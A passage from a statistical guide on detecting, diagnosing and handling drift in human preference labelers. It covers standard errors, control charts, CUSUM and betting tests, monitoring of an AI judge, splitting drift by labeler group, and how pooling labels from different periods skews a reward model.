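For a rate of 60% and 200 labels, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or ±6.8 points. The margins given earlier for OpenAI's baselines come from the same formula, with a rate near 50%.

The fall from 60% to 52% is 2.3 standard errors. If nothing had changed, about 2% of batches would be at least that far from 60% in either direction. This assumes the 60% is exact. If it comes from one earlier batch of 200, that batch has its own sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or 4.9 points. The fall is then 1.6 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

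Averaging the baseline over four earlier batches brings the figure to 2.0 standard errors, and averaging over ten brings it to 2.2. A weekly project therefore gets most of the benefit of a long baseline in its first few months.

### Labels from the same person

Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so 200 labels from ten people usually contain less information than 200 labels from 200 people. If each labeler supplies m labels, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of:

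1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the within-labeler correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between labelers. With an average rate of 60%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that individual labelers' long-run rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With ten labelers and 20 labels each, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 4.8 points, so the fall from 60% to 52% is only 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.3, even if the 60% is exact.

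Spreading the comparisons over more people lowers the factor. With 40 labelers and five labels each, it is 1.2. Uneven workloads raise the factor, to about 2.95 if two people supply 60 labels each and eight supply ten each.

If ρ is unknown, a project can calculate each labeler's reference win rate and divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of labelers. In the example, the standard deviation would be about 15 points, and 15 / √10 again gives about 4.8. This shortcut works when labelers have similar workloads, but the estimate is rough with only ten labelers.

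The correction is too large if the same people label every batch in the same proportions. A labeler who prefers the reference 75% of the time in both March and September raises the rate equally in both months, so the preference cancels in the comparison. The full factor of 1.95 applies when each batch comes from a new set of labelers. Most projects fall between these two cases, which is one reason to compare the same people across periods. The search for a cause also requires this comparison.

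### How many labels a smaller fall requires

A drift check can miss a real change simply because it has too few labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ with a test at the 5% level, a project needs about this many independent labels in each of the two periods:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% level and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. The table applies the formula to a starting rate of 60%. Its last column assumes 4,000 labels of all kinds per batch.

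| Fall in the reference win rate | Labels needed per period | Batches of 200 per period | Share of one 4,000-label batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,230 | 21 | 106% |
| 5 points | 1,530 | 8 | 38% |
| 8 points | 600 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 points | 385 | 2 | 10% |

To detect a 5-point fall between two single batches, the project would have to use 38% of the labels in each for reference comparisons. It could instead keep to 200 reference comparisons a week, which is 5% of its labels, and compare two periods of about eight weeks each. If a long record already gives a precise baseline, about 760 new reference labels are enough, which take roughly four weeks to collect. Many projects cannot detect a 3-point fall, the size in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's invented example about strain, unless they can wait for months.

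More labels do not help much if too few people supply them. If a different group of ten people labeled each period, 1,530 labels would mean 153 per person. With a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same person, the variance would be 8.6 times as large as with independent labels, so the 1,530 labels would give only as much precision as about 178 independent ones. Even unlimited labels from ten people would be equivalent to at most 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent ones. To get more precision, the project would have to recruit more labelers or keep the same people in both periods.

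### The error of testing every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one batch out of 20 when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single planned test, but over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

*Process monitoring using inflated beta regression control chart*, a paper on industrial monitoring, gives formulas for the wait until the first false alarm. If each test has a false alarm rate of α, the average wait is 1/α tests and the median is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α). With weekly tests and α = 5%, the average is 20 weeks and the median is about 14.

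If the project compares every new batch with the same early one, the tests are not independent. If that early batch happened to have a 65% win rate, later batches would repeatedly look low, and it would be easy to mistake the repeated results for confirmation of drift.

One simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 52 tests, each uses a significance level of about 0.1%, so a batch's win rate has to fall below 48.6% to raise an alarm. This makes each test less sensitive. If the true rate had dropped to 52%, a batch would raise an alarm only about one time in six. The project also has to know in advance how many tests it will run.

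### Control limits

Factories have long faced the same problem when they check a production line every day. They usually use a control chart, which plots successive measurements around a center line with a limit on either side. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a software manual, describes the version for proportions, which sets the limits a chosen number of standard errors from the center. With a center of 60% and the common choice of three standard errors, the limits in the example are 49.6% and 70.4%.

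*Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability*, a paper from the software company Minitab, gives a false alarm rate of 0.27% for these limits. That is about one false alarm in 370 batches, or a 13% chance of at least one in a year of weekly batches.

The 52% batch is inside the limits, so it raises no alarm. If the true rate has dropped to 52% and stays there, about one batch in four will fall below 49.6%, so an alarm will take about four weeks on average. Minitab also recommends an alarm when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the center line, which helps detect smaller changes. However, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such extra rules greatly increase the number of false alarms.

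### The cumulative sum chart

A control chart with fixed limits judges each batch separately, so it ignores the evidence in a series of slightly low rates. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds this evidence up. For each batch i, the project calculates zᵢ, the number of standard errors by which the rate is below 60%. It then updates a running sum:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − 0.5)

The sum starts at 0 and returns to 0 whenever it would become negative. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small random falls from building up. The project raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 5. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects rises. The 0.5 is half the size, in standard errors, of the shift the project wants to detect quickly, which here is about one standard error, or 3.5 points.

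The table follows eight invented batches in which the rate drops to about 55% from the third one on.

| Batch | Reference win rate | Standard errors below 60% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.15 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 53% | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 57% | 0.87 | 3.56 |
| 7 | 54% | 1.73 | 4.79 |
| 8 | 55% | 1.44 | 5.74 |

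No batch comes close to the lower control limit of 49.6%, but the sum passes 5 in batch 8. The sum was last at zero in batch 1, which gives a rough date for the change. The average rate since then, 55.4%, is an estimate of the new level.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two charts by their average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. The second column below converts the shifts to the running example.

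| Lasting shift (standard errors) | Shift in the example | Average run length, limits at three standard errors | Average run length, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 points | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 3.5 points | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.9 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM takes about ten weeks to detect a lasting fall of 3.5 points, compared with ten months for fixed limits, and it gives fewer false alarms. Fixed limits are slightly faster for very large shifts, and according to the chapter, people often run both charts together.

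An exponentially weighted moving average does nearly the same job and is easier to explain because it stays in percentage points. After each batch, the project multiplies the old average by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the new rate. After a long period at 60%, three batches at 52% would lower the average to 58.4%, then 57.1%, then 56.1%. With limits that give the same 465-batch run length, the alarm line is about 56.6%. The average falls below it on the third batch, which is also when CUSUM would raise its alarm.

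These run lengths assume that the project knows both the true starting rate and the standard error. If the 60% came from one batch and was one standard error too high, later batches would look 3.5 points low on average, and CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about ten batches. Even if the baseline came from four batches, being off by one standard error would shorten the average wait for a false alarm from 465 batches to 38. The chapter recommends wider limits when the baseline is an estimate and describes a simulation method for choosing them.

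Shared labelers have a similar effect. If each batch comes from a new group of ten people, the true standard error is 4.8 points, so limits based on 3.5 points are too narrow and would give a false alarm about once in 32 batches instead of once in 370.

A project that retrains its labelers after an alarm can check sooner whether the retraining worked by restarting the running sum at 2.5 instead of 0. According to the chapter, this shortens the average wait to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.35 batches, and the average wait for a false alarm only from 465 to 430.

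### A test that allows a look after every label

Control charts need a fixed schedule, but people who run a project may check the results whenever they are worried. A betting test allows them to look after every label without raising the chance of a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the reference win rate has fallen below 60%. For each label, x is 1 if the labeler prefers the reference and 0 if the labeler prefers the baseline, and the gambler's stake is multiplied by:

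1 + λ(0.60 − x)

The number λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is one third, each label for the baseline multiplies the stake by 1.2 and each label for the reference multiplies it by about 0.867. When the true rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.867 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the project raises its alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the project checks the stake.

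In the running example, 104 labels for the reference and 96 for the baseline raise the stake from 1 to 13.7, below the 20 needed for an alarm. At a true rate of 52%, the best λ is 1/3, and the logarithm of the stake then grows by about 0.0131 per label on average. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the test needs roughly 230 independent labels to raise an alarm, a little more than one batch.

The best λ depends on the size of the fall, which the project doesn't know in advance. With λ at one third, the stake hardly grows if the true rate is 56%. With λ at one sixth, the test would detect that smaller fall after about 900 labels. But at a rate of 52%, it would need about 300 labels, compared with 230 when λ is one third. A project can split the starting stake between several values of λ and add up the results, or adjust λ as it goes, provided each bet depends only on earlier labels.

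An uncertain baseline can cause false alarms here too. If the true long-run rate was 58% and the project bets against 60%, a good betting strategy will eventually reach 20 even though nothing has changed. The project can protect itself by betting against the low end of the baseline's plausible range. If the baseline comes from ten batches, the low end would be about 58%, and the test would then need about 410 labels to detect a fall to 52%.

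### Restarting the bet in a long project

The gambler loses money while the labelers are stable. With λ at one third, ten batches with a win rate of exactly 60% would reduce the stake to less than a hundred-billionth of its starting value. If the rate then dropped to 52%, it would take about 2,200 labels, or 11 batches, for the stake to reach 20.

The remedy is to top the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that the original CUSUM does this, and extends the method to data that fit no standard statistical model. Hospitals use the same calculation to monitor surgeons, one patient at a time. With the formula in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a label favoring the baseline would add ln(0.48/0.40) = 0.182 to the running sum, and a label favoring the reference would subtract 0.143. The two changes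 are the logarithms of the gambler's multipliers, 1.2 and 0.867.

A gambler whose stake is topped up after every loss will eventually reach 20 even without drift, so there is no longer a 5% limit on ever having a false alarm. A threshold of 20 now guarantees only an average of at least 20 labels before a false alarm, or a tenth of a batch. Guaranteeing an average of at least a year, or 52 × 200 = 10,400 labels, requires a threshold of 10,400. With that threshold and a starting stake of 1, the test would take about 700 labels to detect a fall to 52%. The guarantee is conservative, and the project team could use simulations to find a lower threshold if they are willing to assume that labels are independent.

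Shin and colleagues demonstrate their method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They set the threshold so that a false alarm takes at least 1,000 games on average, and assume only that no game ends with a margin of more than 80 points. The test detects the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) lists more recent work, including methods for estimating when a change happened after an alarm has gone off.

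*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a hospital version that sets an expected risk for each patient, and a project could likewise give each pair its own starting reference win rate. If labelers usually choose the reference 80% of the time on one pair, a label favoring the baseline is more surprising there and counts for more. The same fall in log-odds gives that label a multiplier of 1.29, compared with 1.125 on a pair that starts at 40%. Using a separate rate for each pair also keeps a batch with an unusual mix of pairs from looking like drift, but the project needs enough early labels to estimate each rate.

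### A betting test on an AI judge

Li applied a betting test to products that a language model judges continuously. When the judge's scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have changed. To tell these apart, Li had the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items with fixed human scores. If the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

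Li bet on this gap in the same way as above. The first dataset contained assistant responses, each scored on five qualities. Li bet on both a rise and a fall for each quality, making ten bets, and raised the alarm when any stake reached 100. By Ville's theorem, each bet then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the ten together have at most a 10% chance. A preference project with several sets of pairs also needs a higher threshold, because each added bet raises the total chance of a false alarm. Three sets, each watched for both rises and falls, would need a threshold of 120 to keep that total to at most 5%.

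Each test run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. With 200 anchors, the test detected the new model version in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 items, or about 100 rescored anchors. Elsewhere, the paper gives a detection rate of 97% for the same change, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the judge changed. On a second dataset, the ratings of summaries from OpenAI's project, the test detected the new version in 50 of 60 runs.

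Because the newer version was more lenient, it could not make the product look worse. For a harder test, Li used the stricter scoring instructions mentioned earlier, which lowered the scores that the product monitor relied on. Under the rule, the judge counted as the cause if the anchor test raised an alarm before the product monitor did or within 300 items afterward. On the first dataset, the rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs, but in only 91 when the wait was 50 items. On the summaries, it was correct in all 120 runs with the 300-item wait. Li's text gives 240 of 240, but the detailed counts add up to 120.

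In half of these runs, the product had also got worse. The rule was designed to report only the problem with the judge in that case, so even when it worked correctly, the drop in product quality went unreported until someone dealt with the judge.

Li also tried the common practice of running a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new anchor score. In runs where nothing changed, this gave false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset and 67% on the second, compared with about 3% on both for the betting test. A method closely related to CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 separate drift-free runs, kept false alarms to 8% on the first dataset but detected the new model version in only 8% of runs. Li tried only one way of tuning this method, so the result doesn't show that CUSUM charts in general are this weak.

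In all of Li's runs, the judge changed after only about 60 anchor scores. The experiments therefore don't show how well the test works after months of stable judgments, when the gambler may have lost most of the stake.

### When the judges are people

Li knew the AI judge's starting rate exactly because Li had saved the original judge's score for every anchor. A project can only estimate its human labelers' starting rate, because they might choose differently if they saw the same pair again the next day.

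The order of the labels also matters when several people contribute. Suppose one labeler prefers the reference 40% of the time and another 80%, for an average of 60%. If the first labeler's 100 labels arrive before any of the second's, the stake in the example rises to about 180, and the project gets a false alarm even though neither labeler has changed. Shuffling the labels within each batch before placing the bets largely solves this, but then the project can only check the stake after each batch is complete.

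Human labels usually arrive in batches, so a CUSUM chart with a baseline from ten or more batches is probably the better choice for routine monitoring. The betting test is more useful when people check the results at unplanned times, or when a false alarm would lead them to discard expensive labels.

People are also likely to change more gradually than an AI judge, which can switch versions instantly. If the reference win rate fell by half a point each week, with no chance variation, the CUSUM chart in the example would raise its alarm in week 12. By then the rate would have fallen 6 points, and the project would have collected almost three months of labels under shifting criteria.

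## Finding the cause of a change

An alarm shows that the reference win rate has moved further than chance would easily explain, but the cause may not be a change in the labelers' criteria. A project should first look for errors in the data and changes to the instructions, the interface or the mix of tasks, because these are the easiest to check. If they don't account for the change, it should look at who gave the labels, and then at which criterion moved.

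### Errors and planned changes

One possible error is that the software records the wrong output as the winner. In the running example, this error in 40% of the labels would cause the rate's entire fall from 60% to 52%.

Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees can reveal this. If labelers normally choose the reference 95% of the time on such one-sided pairs, the same error would cut that to 59%. A change in criteria that lowers the log-odds equally on every pair would take the close calls from 60% to 52%, but the one-sided pairs only from 95% to 93%. One-sided pairs are poor for detecting drift, but a few are worth keeping to distinguish error from a change in criteria.

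Labelers who guess on 80% of comparisons would produce the same two figures as the recording error, 52% and 59%. Pairs of identical outputs, which *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used to check its annotators' attention, can distinguish guessing from the recording error. Swapping two identical outputs changes nothing, but a labeler who guesses will often fail to mark them as equal.

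If a project knows when its instructions or interface changed, it can compare the batches just before and after. It also needs to know how much labels vary between batches without such a change. Chen and colleagues found that the rate of "both are bad" votes moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the eleven largest changes to Arena's voting page. They found the same average at 36 placebo dates, so the page changes probably had little effect. Their dates came from the site's code, which may have changed before visitors saw the new page. A project can avoid this uncertainty by recording when labelers first see each change.

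The project should also save the instruction page itself, because even an example can affect the labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the annotation page's example of an "annoying" sentence was one that rejected an option nobody would choose. The researchers later acknowledged that this may have drawn the annotators' attention to that flaw.

To rule out a change in the task mix, project staff can recalculate the rate using only pairs that appear in both periods. The other tasks labelers did alongside those pairs may still have changed, so staff can also check whether the rate fell among labelers whose other tasks stayed the same.

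### Splitting the fall

Suppose none of this explains the fall, and that everyone who labeled before is still on the project. These continuing labelers now supply half the labels, and their reference win rate has gone from 60% to 58%. New labelers supply the other half and prefer the reference 46% of the time. The total change is:

s × (c₁ − c₀) + (1 − s) × (n₁ − c₀)

Here s is the continuing labelers' share of the new labels, c₀ and c₁ are their rates before and after, and n₁ is the new labelers' rate. The first term is within-labeler drift and the second is pool change:

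0.5 × (58 − 60) + 0.5 × (46 − 60) = −1 − 7 = −8 points

Within-labeler drift therefore accounts for 1 point of the fall and pool change for 7.

Labelers who leave also contribute to the pool change. Suppose they supplied 20% of the earlier labels and preferred the reference 70% of the time, while those who stayed preferred it 57.5% of the time. The earlier overall rate was 60%, and losing the first group lowers it by 2.5 points even if nobody joins. In general, departures add the term −u × (l₀ − c₀) to the formula, where u is the leavers' share of the earlier labels and l₀ is the rate at which they preferred the reference.

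The split depends partly on which share of the work is used to weight the continuing labelers' change. The formula uses their present share, so within-labeler drift is how much higher the new batch's rate would be if those labelers had not changed. With their earlier share, which was 100%, it is how far the rate would have fallen if nobody had joined. That weighting would give 2 points of within-labeler drift and 6 of pool change. Either is reasonable, but the project should choose one in advance and keep to it.

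A group average can also change when no labeler's preferences have. If two continuing labelers prefer the reference 70% and 50% of the time and do equal amounts of work, their average is 60%. It falls to 58% if the second starts to supply 60% of the pair's labels. It is safer to calculate each person's change first and then average those changes.

With only 100 labels from each group, the split between the two causes is imprecise. If the original 60% is exact and the labels are independent, the 95% interval for within-labeler drift runs from −5.8 to +3.8 points, and the interval for pool change runs from −11.9 to −2.1 points. The new labelers clearly lowered the rate, but the continuing labelers may have drifted in either direction or not at all.

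It is harder to conclude that new hires in general differ from earlier ones. If five people supplied the new labels and we use the same correlation as earlier, 0.05, chance differences in who was hired raise the standard error of their rate from 5 to 7 points. The 14-point gap between 46% and 60% is then two standard errors.

### When the total stays the same

Two changes can also offset each other. Suppose the continuing labelers rise from 60% to 68% while the new labelers are at 52%, again with half the labels each. Within-labeler drift adds 4 points and pool change subtracts 4, so the total stays at 60% and triggers no alarm, although the two groups now choose quite differently. If the continuing labelers later leave the project, the rate will drop to 52%, and its staff will look for a recent cause even though the change happened earlier. It therefore makes sense to calculate the split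 regularly, even when the total is steady.

### Hidden repeats

A labeler's average can change between two periods because the labeler drifted or because they happened to receive different pairs. Hidden repeats rule out the second cause by giving labelers comparisons they have already judged, without telling them. If the interface and instructions haven't changed, a consistent shift in one direction on these repeats is good evidence of within-labeler drift.

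*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after its main annotation work. Comparing the two rounds shows the total change between them but not when it happened, so a long project would also need to repeat the labeling along the way.

Some projects already have repeats in their data. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which stock phrases recurred weeks or months apart. The annotator had no record of earlier decisions but labeled the phrases the same way 99.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of label. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, because stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched automatically for prompts with similar meanings that the same person had judged. A project without exact repeats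 could do the same, but some of the changes in judgment would then come from differences between the prompts.

Preference labels are much noisier than grammar labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had slightly preferred one response chose it again three days later in only 17 of 29 cases. Their criteria are unlikely to have shifted much in three days, so labels on close calls will probably change often even without drift.

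The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. McNemar's test uses only the labels that changed and checks whether they moved equally often in each direction. Suppose labelers judge 200 comparisons again and change 80 of their choices. Without drift, about 40 should move toward the reference and 40 away from it. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the two counts would have to differ by at least about 18, which would change the reference's win rate by 9 percentage points.

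A project can also check a labeler's consistency without repeating comparisons. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Guessing gives a circular result a quarter of the time, while a labeler who has adopted new criteria can still be consistent. If circular results become more common when the rate changes, carelessness is a likely cause. The three comparisons should come from the same period, because a labeler who changes criteria between them can also produce a circular result.

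### The timing of repeats in a small study

The appendices of *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* show why the timing of repeats matters. Two annotators labeled 1,000 sentences in two batches, marking each use of "rather than" as "annoying", "legitimate" or "unsure". On the hidden repeats described earlier, most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying", well short of the six changes, all in the same direction, needed for significance under McNemar's test.

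That annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches. This is consistent with the repeats, which would not show a change between batches because the study apparently repeated early items later in the same batch. Repeating 40 first-batch sentences in the second batch would not have helped much either, since a rise of that size would add only about two "annoying" labels. An expected net change of six labels would require about 140 sentences.

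The two batches contained different sentences, but the mix of 2026 papers was nearly the same. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 30 comparisons, and the study compared two annotators. The second batch had a smaller share of sentences from 2019, which almost never annoyed anyone. If annotators stretch a category when examples of it are rare, this change should have lowered the rate.

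In a third set, labeled later, the second annotator's rate for 2026 papers fell back to 5.0%, so chance or a difference between labeling days is a more likely explanation than a lasting change in criteria. The first annotator felt that the phrase became more annoying with repetition. Their rate was about 11.5% in both batches but 17.9% in the third set. That set also included sentences from AI-written papers, so the surrounding items may have caused the rise. An annotator's impression of their own drift is worth following up, but it is weak evidence by itself.

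### Shared comparisons

If new labelers receive different pairs from continuing ones, the pairs may explain the gap between their rates. Giving both groups the same comparisons rules out this explanation. It also gives a better estimate of pool change, but it can't detect drift that both groups share.

The groups should judge these comparisons at about the same time. If one person labels in March and another in September, their disagreement could come from the person or the period. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labeled within a minute, and 0.33 lower when the labels were more than a day apart. The study does not establish that time caused the difference, because people who worked at the same moment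 may have conferred, for example.

A project should look for a change in how much labelers disagree, because low agreement on shared comparisons alone isn't a sign of drift. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators agreed rather poorly on how similar two responses were in meaning (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), although each gave nearly consistent answers on repeated pairs.

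Annotators who rescore old items sometimes agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They may have moved toward a shared standard. However, the study grouped these texts by how much the annotators had first disagreed. If it also selected them on that basis, many of the first scores were probably unusual, and agreement between the annotators would have improved even if their criteria hadn't changed.

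### Which criterion moved

Once a project knows whose labels changed, it can compare results across the sets of pairs it chose to track different criteria. If the rate at which labelers prefer the reference output fell from 60% to 48% on pairs where the reference is shorter, but only from 60% to 56% on pairs of similar length, labelers may have started to value length more. The project should make this comparison separately for continuing and new labelers, because new labelers may have different preferences.

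An annotator's rate can stay steady while the kinds of sentences they mark change. The first annotator in the antithesis study marked the same share of 2026 sentences as annoying in both batches. But among all the sentences marked annoying, the proportion with "we" as their subject rose from 17% to 41%, while it hardly changed among those marked legitimate. The researchers' analysis of the first batch may have made the annotator notice this kind of sentence. The rise could also be a coincidence, since the study tested about 640 grammatical patterns.

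Labelers' written reasons can help confirm a suspected change. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's labeling website gave people room to explain their decisions. A project with such notes could compare how often labelers mention invented facts in March and in September. The person counting the mentions should not know when each note was written. The notes are only a guide, because people can give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

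### One regression for labelers, pairs and periods

A regression can combine much of this evidence by giving each labeler, pair and period its own term:

log-odds of preferring the reference = αⱼ + δᵢ + γₜ

Here αⱼ is labeler j's general tendency to favor the reference outputs, δᵢ is how strongly pair i favors its reference, and γₜ is the shift in period t. Arena's fixed-effects design, described earlier, uses similar terms. In the running example, if both groups judged the same pairs, γ falls by 0.08 and the new labelers' average α is 0.48 below that of the continuing labelers. The regression can also correct for some labelers receiving more of the pairs that favor the reference.

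The estimate of γ depends on people who worked in both periods. If the whole pool changed, the regression could not distinguish a shift in standards from a difference between the two groups. To test whether the weight given to a particular criterion changed, such as length, the project can add a term that multiplies the period by the difference in length.

Regressions on thousands of labels can look more precise than they are, because an event in one week may affect every labeler. When Chen and colleagues allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair, the standard error of their main estimate was 0.07 points a month. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affected a whole week's votes. Two batches are therefore a weak basis for estimating a trend, however many labels they contain.

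### Calendar time, experience and date of joining

Even a large regression cannot fully separate three possible influences on a labeler: the date, their experience on the project and when they joined. If people work continuously, these are tied together:

current month = month of joining + months of experience

Suppose a labeler's reference win rate is always 60% minus one point for each month since the project began. One explanation is that everyone's rate falls by a point each calendar month. Another is that each person's rate falls by a point per month of experience, and people who join a month later start a point lower. For someone who joined in month 4 and has worked for three months, both explanations predict 53%. Their predictions also match for every other combination of joining month and experience, so more labels would not show which explanation is right.

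To separate the effects of experience, calendar date and joining date, the project can make an assumption, for instance that joining date has no effect of its own. It can also look for cases in which one of the three changes without the others. When a labeler takes three months off, the calendar date advances but their experience doesn't grow. If everyone's labels change suddenly in one week, the cause is probably tied to the calendar date, because nobody's experience or joining date jumped that week.

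The number of labels a person has completed is a better measure of experience than the number of months worked, because people work at different speeds. Arena visitors chose how often to vote, but a paid project could randomly assign some labelers more work, which would be a fairer test of the effect of experience.

### When the researchers have changed too

New labels from the researchers, who set the standard, can show whether the labelers' judgments have moved away from theirs. The researchers should judge the reference comparisons independently and without seeing the labelers' choices. In OpenAI's project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, and about 95% after discussing them. Discussion makes the labels more consistent, but it can also lead everyone to a new standard, as with observers who drift together.

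Researchers can drift too, so they need both fresh labels and the judgments they saved near the start for the same pairs. The table shows three possible results when the labelers and the researchers both began at 60%.

| Researchers now | Labelers now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | The labelers changed and the researchers did not |
| 52% | 52% | Both groups changed, or something else affected both |
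| 52% | 60% | The researchers changed and the labelers did not |

Without the saved judgments, the second row would look like good agreement, and the third might lead the researchers to retrain labelers who had kept to the original standard.

Saved judgments are most useful if they include each person's choice on each pair, the date, the instructions and a short reason. A project also needs enough of them. With 200 independent labels in each period, a fall from 60% to 52% is only 1.6 standard errors. Three researchers who each judge 200 pairs would raise that to about 2.8.

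If both groups have changed their choices, the project can ask several outsiders to judge the pairs using only the original instructions and examples. If the outsiders mostly make the old choices, the two groups have probably drifted from the written standard. If they make the new ones, the instructions may always have allowed both readings, or people in general may now expect something different from AI outputs. Neither result shows which choices are better. The researchers may have become careless about coverage since March, or they may have learned to notice invented facts they used to miss.

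## What to do with the labels after drift

After a project confirms drift and finds its likely cause, the team still has labels from two periods, made under different criteria. Before changing any labels, the team has to decide which criteria the finished model should follow. They could choose the original instructions, the better understanding that labelers may have gained through practice, or what users want now. These can conflict. For example, the instructions might specify short summaries, while experienced labelers have come to prefer complete ones and most users would like bullet points.

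### Which standard to follow

A project has good reason to restore the original standard if its labelers changed because of something unrelated to quality, such as fatigue or a habit picked up from colleagues. The same applies if the instructions set a rule that labelers have no authority to change, such as one about medical advice, or if the project needs to compare new results with old ones. The drawback is that the original standard's mistakes also return. If labelers have learned to notice invented facts, returning to the March standard means rewarding some of those facts again.

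The standard labelers apply after drift may be better informed than the original. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments people make while using a model can mislead, because some consequences of an answer only appear later. This is a reason to prefer the later labels only if labelers found out about those consequences. Months of comparing answers without seeing their results can make labelers better at reading answers, but it doesn't teach them which answers work.

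Drift among labelers is also weak evidence of a change among users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference training bases what a model should do mainly on annotators' preferences and fixes those preferences at the time of collection. It cites an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are only proxies for values, norms and reasons, so they can't be the target. If that is right, a change in labelers' choices is not enough reason for a project to adopt the new ones. A project that wants to follow its users can ask a sample of them to judge the reference comparisons.

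It can be hard to tell why people change their answers, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Change or Noise?* They showed people 60 pairs of hypothetical patients per session and asked which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time on average. Those with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on.

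The researchers offer two explanations for this simplification. People may have grown tired and concentrated on whatever mattered most to them, in which case a model should probably ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what they believed, in which case their later choices are the better guide. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, and they conclude that such studies also need to collect people's reasons.

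For evaluations, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting one measure with a fixed standard and another with the current one, since a measure of satisfaction should reflect real increases in what users need. Using both standards is harder in training because a single policy needs one standard for each criterion, though the choice can differ between criteria. For example, a project team could keep its labelers' new attention to invented facts but retrain them to drop a new preference for long answers. The team should choose the standards before seeing which ones make its latest policy look better.

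### What pooling does

The easiest option is to leave all the labels in one dataset. Suppose labelers preferred a chatty style to a formal one in 60% of comparisons before the change and 40% after it, with equal numbers of labels from each period. The pooled share is 50%, so a reward model fitted to all the labels gives the two styles a score difference of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, even though labelers favored the chatty style before the change and the formal style after it.

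Training usually penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting model. If both styles earn the same reward, the penalty pulls the policy toward the style it started with, even though labelers had a preference in both periods.

If the project has 30,000 early labels and only 10,000 late ones, the pooled share preferring the chatty style is 55%, and the reward model favors that style even though current labelers like it less. No one chose this standard. It resulted from how much labeling was done in each period, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same result for labelers in different psychological states, where the reward model fits the average preference across the states.

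Pooling also weakens a preference when only its strength has changed. If 90% of labelers preferred the accurate output early on and 50% do later, the pooled share is 70%, which implies a score difference of 0.85, compared with 2.20 from the early labels alone.

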